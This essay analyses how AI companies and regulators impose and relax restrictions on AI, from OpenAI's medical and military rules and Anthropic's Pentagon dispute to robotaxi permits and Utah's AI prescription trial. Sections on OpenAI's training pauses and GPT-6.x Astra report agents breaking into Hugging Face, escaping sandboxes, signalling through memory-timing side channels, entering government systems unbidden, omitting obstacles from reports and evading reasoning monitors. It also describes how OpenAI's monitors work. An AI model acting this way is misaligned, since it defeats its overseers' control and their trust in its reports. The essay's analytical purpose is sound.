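OpenAI gave reliability as the reason for its early rules on medicine. In March 2023 it told developers not to use its models to tell people whether they had a health condition or how to treat one, explaining that it had not fine-tuned the models to give medical information. In January 2024 it relaxed the rules to let developers offer tailored medical advice if a qualified professional reviewed it and users knew that AI was being used and what its limits were.

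The version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* online in October 2025 applied a similar rule to everybody. It banned tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". ChatGPT continued to answer medical and legal questions, as Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT will still offer medical and legal advice* reported, although many users had concluded that it would stop. OpenAI had promoted GPT-5 a few months earlier as a source of help with health.

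Lawyers read the rule mainly as protection for OpenAI. The law firm Baker Donelson's *OpenAI updates usage policies* told clients that the tools would work as before and that the changes tried to limit liability for the tools' output. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* also describes the change as shifting responsibility to users. OpenAI's terms of use go further and forbid people to use output about a person to make credit, employment, medical or other important decisions about them. If those terms hold up in court, OpenAI pays a smaller share of the losses from bad answers, so it has less reason to stop its chatbot from giving them.

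The current rule, in force since 20 November 2026, applies only to people who build or offer tools that give others tailored advice of this kind. As written, it no longer covers someone who asks ChatGPT about their own symptoms. It also forbids customers from suggesting that the AI holds professional credentials.

Meanwhile, OpenAI has expanded its own health products, after first collecting some evidence. In May 2025 it published HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with grading criteria written by 262 physicians. In January 2026 it launched ChatGPT Health, which can connect to a user's medical records, and said the product was not for diagnosis or treatment. OpenAI still tests new models on HealthBench. Its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a different model, GPT-6.1 Terra, includes HealthBench results.

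A good average score on conversations is weak evidence about emergencies, though. Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026, *Nature Medicine*) gave ChatGPT Health written cases and found that it recommended care that was not urgent enough in about half of the emergencies. Written cases have limits, but OpenAI needed a test of this kind before the launch. The expansion was therefore justified for general explanations of health, but not for advice on whether to go to hospital.

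The wording of OpenAI's broadest limit on consequential tasks has become stricter. Customers may not automate high-stakes actions without human review in areas such as medicine, credit, insurance, employment and critical infrastructure. The 2025 version mentioned only decisions. The new one adds actions, transactions and submissions, so it clearly covers agents. But the policy doesn't require the review to be effective, and in Anthropic's test of permission requests, people refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands.

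### The military bans at OpenAI and Google

Until January 2024, OpenAI's rules also banned the use of its models for "military and warfare". On 10 January the company deleted that phrase but kept a ban on using its services to develop or use weapons. In its changelog, OpenAI described the update only as making the rules clearer and more specific to each service. After the news site The Intercept noticed the deletion, OpenAI said that some national security work fitted its mission, such as helping DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, develop cybersecurity tools.

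That is a fair reason to narrow a very broad ban, since software that does an army's payroll carries much less risk than software that picks targets. But OpenAI offered no evidence that its models were reliable, and it went on to take more consequential work. In December 2024 it announced a partnership with Anduril, a weapons maker, on defences against drones, and in June 2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million.

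The November 2026 rules require national security, intelligence and law enforcement customers to get OpenAI's review and approval. For these customers, and for services that give other people direct access to its models, OpenAI has returned to requiring prior approval, which it gave up in 2022. It can also grant a specific partner an exception for a specific use. It says it considers factors such as the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments to comply. The factors it names, which are not a complete list, do not include a measured error rate on the proposed task.

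Google's ban was a moral commitment from the start. In 2018, thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used Google's AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract and published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons, other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people, and surveillance that violated international norms. Google said it would still work with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

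On 4 February 2025, Google removed its list of AI uses it would not pursue. In the announcement, Google's AI laboratory head, Demis Hassabis, and another senior executive, James Manyika, cited a global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. They promised human oversight and testing but did not claim that AI had become reliable enough for weapons, and the original objection to weapons work was not about reliability.

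Google's pledge lasted more than six and a half years, but the company began moving back towards defence work long before it ended. In December 2022 it won a share of a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $9 billion. In December 2025, after Google had dropped the pledge, the Pentagon gave its staff access to the company's Gemini models for unclassified work such as research and drafting documents, not for controlling weapons.

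### Anthropic and autonomous weapons

In a 2026 dispute with the US Defense Department, Anthropic refused to give up its ban on certain military uses and cited reliability as part of its reason. The department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, began using Anthropic's Claude models in March 2025 under a special usage policy for government. According to Anthropic's account in court, relayed in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the department insisted in September 2025 on having Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

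Anthropic, by its own account, gave up most of its restrictions because a customer demanded it. It kept two, on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, for different reasons. In a statement in February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved, might prove critical to national defence. But he called today's AI systems "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He had offered to work with the department on making the systems more reliable, and it had not accepted. In another statement, quoted by TechCentral.ie, he objected to mass surveillance on the grounds that it violates fundamental rights.

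Better models could therefore make the weapons ban unnecessary, but not the surveillance ban. Amodei offered joint research as a way to justify expanding the permitted uses, but he didn't give an error rate or a test that would satisfy Anthropic. Without one, the department couldn't know when the ban would end, and outsiders can't check whether the reliability argument is sincere.

The Pentagon said at the time that it did not want to use AI for illegal mass surveillance or for weapons that operate without human involvement. It objected that a supplier wanted to decide which lawful uses the military could make of a product. The objection has some merit, because a commander can't plan around a model that may refuse an order for reasons its maker chose, and elected governments normally decide how armies fight. But if the Pentagon really had no plans for such weapons, it could have kept Claude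 under the two bans without losing anything it then wanted.

Instead, the Pentagon threatened to label Anthropic a security risk and to use emergency powers to force it to supply Claude without the limits. According to TechRadar's *We cannot in good conscience accede to their request*, Amodei called these threats "inherently contradictory" because one treated Claude as dangerous and the other as essential. On 4 March the department formally designated the company a supply chain risk. According to Thubron's *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon*, Anthropic is reportedly the first American company to receive this label, which the government more commonly uses for foreign adversaries.

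The designation shut Anthropic out of Pentagon work less than a year after it signed a $200 million contract. Defence contractors must now certify that they do not use Claude in their work for the military, so Anthropic loses business from them too. Anthropic could still sell to other federal agencies, and Claude became more popular with consumers during the dispute. A company with many other customers can survive such a loss more easily than one that sells mainly to the military.

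Anthropic's rivals xAI and OpenAI took the work. xAI accepted the "all lawful uses" terms for classified systems, and OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. OpenAI said it had kept bans on mass domestic surveillance and on directing autonomous weapons. But its published contract language on weapons applies only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The weapons restriction therefore depends partly on a policy that the department can change.

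OpenAI also said that it would run its models only on cloud servers, with its own safety systems, and not on weapons. A technical limit like this is harder to bypass than a clause in a contract. It would prevent a drone from carrying the model, but a model on a remote server might still be able to choose the drone's target.

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the government had used two different laws. In August, a federal judge in California struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). But on 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two to one. The judges in the majority accepted that Anthropic may have had noble intentions, but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal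 Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). They found it reasonable to fear that the company might alter Claude to stop it from doing work that the contract allowed.

If that reasoning stands, a developer that trains safety limits into a model could count as a supply chain risk, however good its reasons. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling would presumptively apply to every government contractor. That may overstate the ruling's scope, since most contractors, unlike AI developers, don't build products that refuse tasks.

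Anthropic asked the court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed this on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems, and Anthropic's two bans remain in place.

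### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In the same week that Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms, Anthropic dropped its own commitment to pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its safeguards. The commitment was part of the original Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. The policy sets out the safeguards that increasingly capable models need, both against misuse, such as help with biological weapons, and against models that act on their own in dangerous ways.

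Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, no longer contains that pledge. Anthropic can now carry on without adequate safeguards if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. In place of the pledge, it publishes a safety roadmap and regular reports on its models' risks.

Anthropic justified the change by arguing that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace. It said the developer that paused would also fall behind in safety research, which it can do best on the most capable models. Anthropic added that tests for dangerous abilities often gave ambiguous results, and that no single company might be able to build the strongest safeguards alone. Holden Karnofsky, who had predicted in 2023 that competition would tempt developers to skimp on precautions, worked at Anthropic by then and publicly took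 much of the responsibility for the change.

Critics replied that a promise to pause is useful only when pausing would hurt the company, and that this is when a company will find its lead too small to pause. Chris Painter of METR, who saw a draft, took the change as a sign that methods for assessing and controlling risk were not keeping up with AI's capabilities. He also worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

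Anthropic may be right that a long pause by one company would do little good. But every leading developer can make the same argument, and if they all do, none of them will pause. The new policy also resembles the worst case in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's racing model, where the leading developer is only as careful as its lead allows.

The old pledge was already weaker than it looked, because from October 2024 a footnote in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival passed the same danger threshold without equivalent protection. Version 3.0 of the policy widened that exception so far that it replaced the rule. Anthropic didn't justify the change with evidence that its models had become safer, so the change eroded the restriction, even if the old pledge would have done more harm than good.

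### OpenAI's training pauses

Six months later, OpenAI paused some of its work without waiting for its rivals. It did so because its own agents had broken into Hugging Face in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped its most capable models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. Some of this work resumed fairly quickly under tighter controls.

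OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, on the latest models it meant to release. The pause lasted two weeks, but OpenAI kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold for longer while it ran smaller tests and collected evidence that the model would behave as intended. On 7 August, OpenAI found that its next model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework, and it halted any Astra work that didn't meet stricter security rules.

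These restrictions were real but narrow. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller-scale training continued throughout. OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August, ten days after announcing that it was on hold, and began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some releases but neither was stopping. Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause.

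The safeguards OpenAI added will cost more than the pause did if it keeps them. Before the break-in, it had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools. Now, for models above a certain ability, detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step of its output and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If staff can't rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to stop the run. The company estimates the monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. A rival that skips the monitoring avoids this expense, just as the refund company with the unchecked agent undercuts the one that abstains.

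The new controls did not prevent another escape. On 20 September, a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI again suspended training of its most capable models. This time it used teams of AI agents to attack its defences. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them leave their test environments and reach the live internet. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* describes an experiment in which agents in separate environments passed information to each other through tiny differences in the timing of a processor's memory.

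OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. It kept one restriction, under which its most advanced models now train on stored copies of web pages without a connection to the live internet.

This is one of the clearest cases of a developer testing before a restart, but OpenAI tested the security of the environment, not the models' reliability. It also designed the test, judged the result and decided when to resume. The company says it found no route to the internet that agents could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. There could still be a difficult route, or one that its testers missed.

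### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

OpenAI's decision in late September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, was a more direct response to unreliability. In internal tests, the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it reported its work to users, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). A refund agent with those faults might pay a customer from an account it had no permission to use, and then leave that out of its report.

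Failures like this had already occurred outside the laboratory. UA.News' *OpenAI cancels October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests* describes an OpenAI agent assigned to research health spending in Australia. When it met obstacles, it logged in to a government statistics service and got into three more government systems. The article also reports that in cybersecurity trials by the UK AI Security Institute, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic took real actions without permission in 10 of 122 runs (8%). Some of those tasks were difficult or impossible to complete within the rules, so this rate does not predict how often agents would do the same in ordinary work, although agents at real companies will sometimes face impossible tasks too.

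Most of the restrictions on GPT-6 Astra, the model that OpenAI did release in September, are instead aimed at people who would misuse it. The model refuses to write working demonstrations of software attacks, and automated systems can stop work that looks like hacking. The exception is that business customers get access only if an administrator turns it on. The Next Web (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to give vetted security teams a version that refuses less. Wider access for these teams is reasonable because they are trusted, and doesn't require the model to make fewer mistakes.

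OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model was better than its predecessor at staying within its authorised scope. Six days after the release, the company expanded its account of the model's limitations, acknowledging in the changelog of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

OpenAI has not released GPT-6.1 Astra, but it released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, less than two months after scrapping the earlier version. Bloomberg notes that the release came days before Anthropic's stock market debut, and that OpenAI claimed to beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost. The delay was therefore short, and OpenAI was under strong pressure to end it.

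OpenAI tested GPT-6.2 before releasing it and published the results in the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). The newsletter thezvi quotes the card's summary in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. On most tests of whether it behaves as intended, GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. Poor reporting was one of the two faults for which OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1. The summary compares the new model with GPT-6, not GPT-6.1, so it may well be an improvement on GPT-6.1, but its reporting is less reliable than that of the model customers already had.

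The tests are also harder to trust than before. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. A good score is therefore weaker evidence than the same score from the older model. The newsletter's writer goes further and argues that equal scores mean OpenAI is losing ground. That overstates the case a little, because a model can notice a test and still behave the same way outside it. The restriction on GPT-6.1 Astra ended with evidence about its successor, but that evidence doesn't clearly show that OpenAI fixed both problems.

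### What came before each change

The table covers only restrictions well known enough to leave a public record, so it can't show how often developers' restrictions fail.

| Restriction | Main reason for it | Pressure | What happened | Did reliability evidence come first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's approval of each GPT-3 product | Misuse and errors | Probably the number of applications | Ended in October and November 2022 | None given |
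| OpenAI's military ban | Physical harm | Demand for national security work | Narrowed in January 2024; approval by case in 2026 | None given |
| OpenAI's limits on medical advice | Unreliability, later also liability | Demand for health advice | Relaxed in 2024 and 2026; own health products expanded | Partly, from graded conversations |
| Google's weapons pledge | Moral objection | Competition between countries; defence contracts | Dropped in February 2025 | None given, and it would not have met the objection |
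| Anthropic's ban on use in fully autonomous weapons | Unreliability | Loss of Pentagon work | Still in force in November 2026 | No change to justify |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause | Misuse and loss of control | Rival developers | Dropped in February 2026 | No |
| OpenAI's training pauses | Agents escaping their limits | Cost, delay and rivals | Ended after weeks; internet access still cut off | Yes, mainly on security |
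| OpenAI's block on GPT-6.1 Astra | Unreliability | Rivals | Still unreleased; GPT-6.2 released in November 2026 | Yes for GPT-6.2, with one fault worse than in GPT-6 |

The developers that did test first had recently suffered a public failure or seen their own model fail a test. OpenAI could name the flaw it had to fix before training resumed. Google and Anthropic had no comparable test to pass when they dropped their pledges, and Anthropic has still not published such a test for autonomous weapons, where it says reliability is the obstacle.

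## Case histories of restrictions set by law and regulators

An AI developer that restricts its own system also decides when the restriction ends. A law or permit gives that decision to officials who don't profit from the system, although they usually know less about it than the developer does. Such legal restrictions have the longest record for driverless taxis, medical software and police facial recognition. Newer laws cover AI that helps decide who gets a job or a loan.

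### California's permits for robotaxis

A robotaxi company in California needs permission from two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether its cars may drive on public roads with nobody at the wheel, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether they may carry paying passengers. The company tests with a safety driver first, then without one, and only then applies to run a commercial service. The DMV permit specifies the areas and conditions in which the cars may drive, and the company must apply again before expanding them.

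On paper, companies therefore have to qualify for each expansion. The DMV made its requirements more explicit in April 2026. According to the law firm Covington (2026), an ordinary car must now cover at least 100,000 miles before it can operate commercially without a driver, and seven kinds of change, including changes to the days of operation, require a modified permit and more test miles.

The mileage alone is weak evidence of safety. By the 3/*n* rule, 100,000 miles without an injury crash rule out only injury-crash rates above 30 per million miles, while human drivers in the cities where Waymo operates have about 3.8. Showing that a car causes fewer serious injuries than human drivers do would take about 14 million miles without a serious injury. The DMV therefore has to rely mainly on other evidence, such as simulations and the company's own account of how it tests its software.

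Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, has expanded furthest. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) records that the Commission let Waymo charge for driverless rides in San Francisco and part of San Mateo County in August 2023. In 2022, Waymo had driven only 70,000 miles without a driver in San Francisco. The first large comparison with human drivers came out in December 2023, four months after the approval. It covered 7.1 million miles, mostly in Phoenix, and found that Waymo had 80% fewer injury crashes. The DMV may have seen more evidence before the approval than the public did.

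In January 2024 the DMV added parts of Los Angeles to Waymo's approved area. Waymo had driven only 140,000 miles there without a driver the year before, far too few to estimate an injury rate, so the case for Los Angeles rested on the record in other cities. By March 2025, when the DMV added San José, an insurance study had covered 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that the study found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. Nobody protested the San José extension when the Commission considered it.

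The largest expansion, in November 2025, covered the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California down to the Mexican border, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. The DMV also approved a new vehicle, the Ojai. Waymo had a long record by then, but its published crash rates combine all its software and hardware versions, so they can't show how the Ojai performs.

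The lack of public evidence is clearer for freeways than for new areas, where evidence increasingly came before permission. Waymo began carrying paying passengers on Bay Area freeways that same month, according to KQED's *Waymo Expands Service to Bay Area Freeways and San José Airport*. It had already been driving its own employees on freeways in Phoenix since early 2024, but its public safety figures still exclude freeways because it hasn't driven enough miles on them for a statistical comparison.

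The agencies divide their work in a way that leaves it unclear who should assess some harms. San Diego's transit agency protested against Waymo's latest expansion because stalled robotaxis might block its buses and trolleys, as it said had happened during San Francisco's power cut in December 2025. It also objected to the effect on taxi drivers and the lack of local control. Commission staff ruled that none of these were valid grounds for a protest. They asked Waymo how it protects riders during breakdowns and keeps unaccompanied children out of its cars, and approved the expansion in August 2026 after it answered.

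Permits also do little to limit the number of rides. eWeek's *Waymo Wins Approval for Wider Robotaxi Service Across California* reports that Waymo reached 500,000 paid rides a week in March 2026 and wants to reach a million. Under the new rules, the DMV can limit a fleet's size, location and speed when public safety requires it, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

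### How safe the cars are

The newest peer-reviewed crash rates come from Waymo's own researchers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver, and sorts crashes into 11 types. No type was significantly more common for Waymo's cars than for human drivers.

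*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is an independent study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, and has not yet passed peer review. Robotaxi crash reports can't be compared directly with those for human drivers, because robotaxi companies had to report any contact at all, including a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park, while people often don't report crashes that the law says they should. The researchers therefore read the robotaxi reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They found that only 22% of 736 crashes met this standard, counting the doubtful ones.

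Waymo also publishes updated figures on its website, using the same methods as its peer-reviewed papers. The intervals in the last two rows below are rough calculations from the crash counts.

| Analysis | Miles without a driver | Result compared with human drivers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues, peer-reviewed | 56.7 million | 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections | 87% to 99% |
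| Teoh and colleagues, independent preprint | About 50 million | 68% fewer crashes worth reporting to police | About 60% to 76% |
| Waymo's website, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death | About 85% to 99% |

The last row amounts to three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Only a serious fault in the method would remove a difference that large.

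Results for individual cities are much less reliable. Waymo finds its largest reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco (90%) and its smallest in Los Angeles (65%). For police-reportable crashes, IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) finds a smaller reduction in San Francisco (35%) than in Los Angeles (71%). Both could be right, since the periods and kinds of crash differ, but these numbers are not a sound basis for ranking cities. In Austin, IIHS found 4% more crashes than among human drivers. Collision Repair Mag notes that Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there, so one more or one fewer crash would have changed the result substantially.

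The human benchmark includes drunk and exhausted drivers and many old cars, so a sober driver in a new car is a harder standard. The insurance study partly allowed for this by comparing Waymo with the newest human-driven cars, and still found 86% and 90% fewer claims, but it couldn't separate out sober drivers. Waymo says it still hasn't driven enough to test whether its cars cause fewer deaths. Roughly 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven, so even a fleet with no deaths would need to drive about 250 million miles to show a lower rate.

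None of this applies to Waymo's competitors. US law requires them to report crashes but not miles driven, and only Waymo publishes its mileage, so outsiders can't calculate the other companies' crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types across all companies, which shows how their cars tend to crash but not how often. California's new rules will require mileage data. IIHS's president says the current federal system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

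### Cruise and Tesla

In August 2023, the Commission approved paid services by Waymo and by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, on the same day. Eight weeks later, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, and then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash. It said that the cars were unsafe and Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. The DMV also said that it had learned from another agency that the car dragged the woman, and that Cruise hadn't shown it that part of the video. Cruise disputed this at first. A law firm that Cruise hired later found that Cruise's staff had tried to play the full video over a poor connection and had failed to mention the dragging. General Motors stopped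 funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

A regulator can therefore withdraw permission quickly, even from a large company, if it finds out what happened. But the evidence required for approval in 2023 didn't distinguish Waymo from Cruise. Both companies passed the same permit process and won approval to expand on the same day. Waymo's expansion looks well founded today, while Cruise's ended in under three months.

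The public data don't show whether Cruise's cars were much worse drivers than other companies' cars. Teoh and colleagues judged 35% of Cruise's reported crashes serious enough to involve the police, compared with 18% to 19% for other companies. Without Cruise's mileage, it is impossible to tell from these figures how often its cars crashed.

Unlike Waymo, Tesla sells driving software to ordinary car owners, who must watch the road and remain responsible. California doesn't count this software, called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), as driverless, so Tesla could release it to many customers without the permits Waymo needed. When Tesla opened a small robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, it put an employee in the passenger seat and nobody at the wheel. Texas had no permit process like California's at the time. In the Bay Area, where Tesla lacked driverless permits, its ride service used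 a human driver. This difference suggests that the permit requirement, rather than Tesla's own doubts about the software, kept Tesla from removing the driver in California.

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) discusses the claim that drivers using Tesla's software go about 1.5 million miles between minor collisions, compared with about 0.23 million for the benchmark, which makes them roughly seven times safer than the average driver. But the average driver's car is often old and lacks modern safety features. The figure also measures the software and an attentive owner together, so it can't show how the software would do alone, and using it to justify removing the person would erode the restriction.

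### What waiting costs

If the cars were already safer than people, every month of delay may have caused injuries. Waymo's figures imply about three fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers, and one fewer serious crash per five million. If the wait for the Commission's approval in 2026 prevented 10 million miles of robotaxi driving in the new areas, and people drove those miles instead, there would have been about 31 extra injury crashes, two of them serious.

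The true figure is probably lower. Nine months passed between the DMV's approval in November 2025 and the Commission's in August 2026, but Waymo took more than two of those months to file its application, and it said its rollout would be gradual. A company with a limited number of cars can also use them where it already has permission, so a car that can't go to San Diego may prevent just as many crashes in Los Angeles. Delay does the most harm when permits, rather than the supply of cars, limit growth. The figure also depends on whose driving the robotaxis replace. Many of their passengers would otherwise have taken a taxi or a hired ride, and there is no public data on how safely those drivers drive.

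Waymo cites a study by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, that modelled the choice between releasing driverless cars when they are slightly better than human drivers and waiting until they are much better. Early release generally prevented more harm, but that conclusion depends on early crashes not stopping the whole programme. Teoh and colleagues point out that single crashes were enough to shut down Cruise's programme and Uber's, whose test car killed a pedestrian in 2018. A cautious permit process may save more lives over twenty years than are lost to the delay in the first two, if it prevents a crash that turns the public against the technology. No one can measure this benefit, and a company or regulator can use it to justify almost any delay.

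Hindsight also makes the early delays look worse than they were. In the summer of 2023, the Commission didn't yet have the 271 million miles of results, and one of its two applicants was Cruise.

### Medical devices and general chatbots

American law restricts medical AI by its intended use. The maker states what the software is for, such as flagging possible strokes on brain scans, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews it for that purpose. Most devices reach the market after the maker shows that they are substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A maker must generally apply again to claim a new use. The FDA can also approve a plan for changes in advance, so the maker can update the software within set limits.

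At its best, FDA review requires evidence on the exact task. In 2018 the agency authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system to diagnose diabetic eye disease without a specialist reading the images. The company had tested it on 900 patients in primary care clinics, where it would be used. But some devices are cleared because they are equivalent to an older device, which can be much weaker evidence. Doctors may also use a cleared device for a purpose that the FDA never reviewed.

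In January 2026 the FDA narrowed the range of software it reviews. Congress had already exempted software that only supports a doctor's decision and lets the doctor check the reasoning. Under its earlier guidance, the FDA generally treated software that gave a single recommendation as a device. It now says it won't enforce the rules against such software when only one option is medically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. It also loosened its limits on wearable devices that estimate measures such as blood pressure for general wellness.

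The FDA presented this as a way to reduce unnecessary regulation. The exemption depends on doctors catching the software's mistakes, but the FDA didn't point to trials showing that they do, and the dermatology physicians caught only about a third. The change may still be sensible for low-risk advice, since reviewing everything would be slow and expensive, but it widened the scope of medical AI without evidence that the doctors' checks that replaced the review work.

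General chatbots largely escape these rules because their makers don't claim a medical purpose, even though the risk depends on how people use the chatbots. A person can describe chest pain to ChatGPT Health and get an answer that no regulator has reviewed. A small company that sold the same advice as a heart diagnosis would need the FDA's permission.

An Illinois law of August 2025 bans anyone from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides it. Professionals may use AI for scheduling and notes, but not to make decisions about treatment. The state can fine offenders up to $10,000 per violation. At least one company, the maker of the therapy app Ash, responded by blocking users in Illinois. People there can still talk to a general chatbot about their depression, as long as nobody sells it as therapy. The ban may therefore remove products built for therapy while leaving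 general chatbots available. Nobody has published a count of how many people stopped using AI for emotional support or switched from therapy apps to general chatbots.

### Utah's trial of AI prescriptions

In January 2026, Utah let a company called Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions, which state and federal law would not normally allow. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Utah waived the requirements and that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene.

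The trial limits the AI to renewing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days, and only for drugs that a licensed professional has already prescribed. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary that first appeared in a medical journal, reports that 192 drugs are permitted, for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* adds that the list excludes painkillers, drugs for attention disorders, and injections.

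Supervision is supposed to loosen in stages. Doctors check renewals for the first 250 patients before the prescriptions reach a pharmacy, and renewals for the next 1,000 patients afterwards, according to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Becker's reports a stricter first stage of 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. That would be the better rule, because a good record with blood-pressure pills is little evidence of how the system will handle antidepressants. Healthesystems, a pharmacy benefits manager, says that pharmacists can refer any renewal to a Doctronic doctor and that Doctronic must send the state monthly reports.

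These numbers of patients are large enough to reveal common mistakes but too small to reliably reveal rare ones. If the AI seriously harmed one patient in 500, there would be a 61% chance that none of the first 250 patients would be seriously harmed. Even if 1,250 patients were treated without serious harm, that would rule out only rates of serious harm above about 1 in 400. The thresholds are also based on the number of patients rather than the number of successes, so a company could reach them with poor results. The state would then have to refuse to let it move on.

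The Doctronic pilot in Utah has not yet moved past its current stage. After five months, the AI had recommended renewal in 72% of cases and sent the rest to a doctor. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that doctors agreed with 91% of its recommendations. They therefore disagreed in about 6.5% of all requests. Some of those disagreements may have been excessive caution by the doctor and others dangerous errors by the AI, but the 91% figure doesn't separate them.

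Before the trial, Doctronic had told the state that its AI matched doctors' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. The lower figure for renewals isn't directly comparable, because the task is different. The doctors who judged the renewals work for Doctronic, and the state has started its own review.

Utah's medical board wants the state's trial of AI prescription renewals stopped (Constantin, 2026, *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*). The state has replied that doctors still review every renewal, TechTarget reports. That is a strong answer for now, since the AI hasn't yet acted alone, but it will stop being true once the trial reaches its later stages.

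Pressure to widen the trial began early. One of Doctronic's founders told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that he hopes the AI will eventually order tests and analyse the results. The company has also held talks with Texas, Arizona and Missouri. A state that copies Utah's permission before Utah has its results would be treating the trial's existence as evidence. Patients would also gain if the trial succeeds, especially in rural areas with few doctors, where people may go without medicine for several weeks if an AI can't renew their prescriptions.

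### Police facial recognition

Facial recognition software compares a photograph, often from a security camera, with a database of faces and returns the closest matches. In January 2020, police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams in front of his family for a theft he hadn't committed, after the software matched his old driving licence photo to a blurred image of the thief. By January 2025, The Washington Post had counted at least eight wrongful arrests of this kind in the United States. In most of the known cases, the person arrested was Black.

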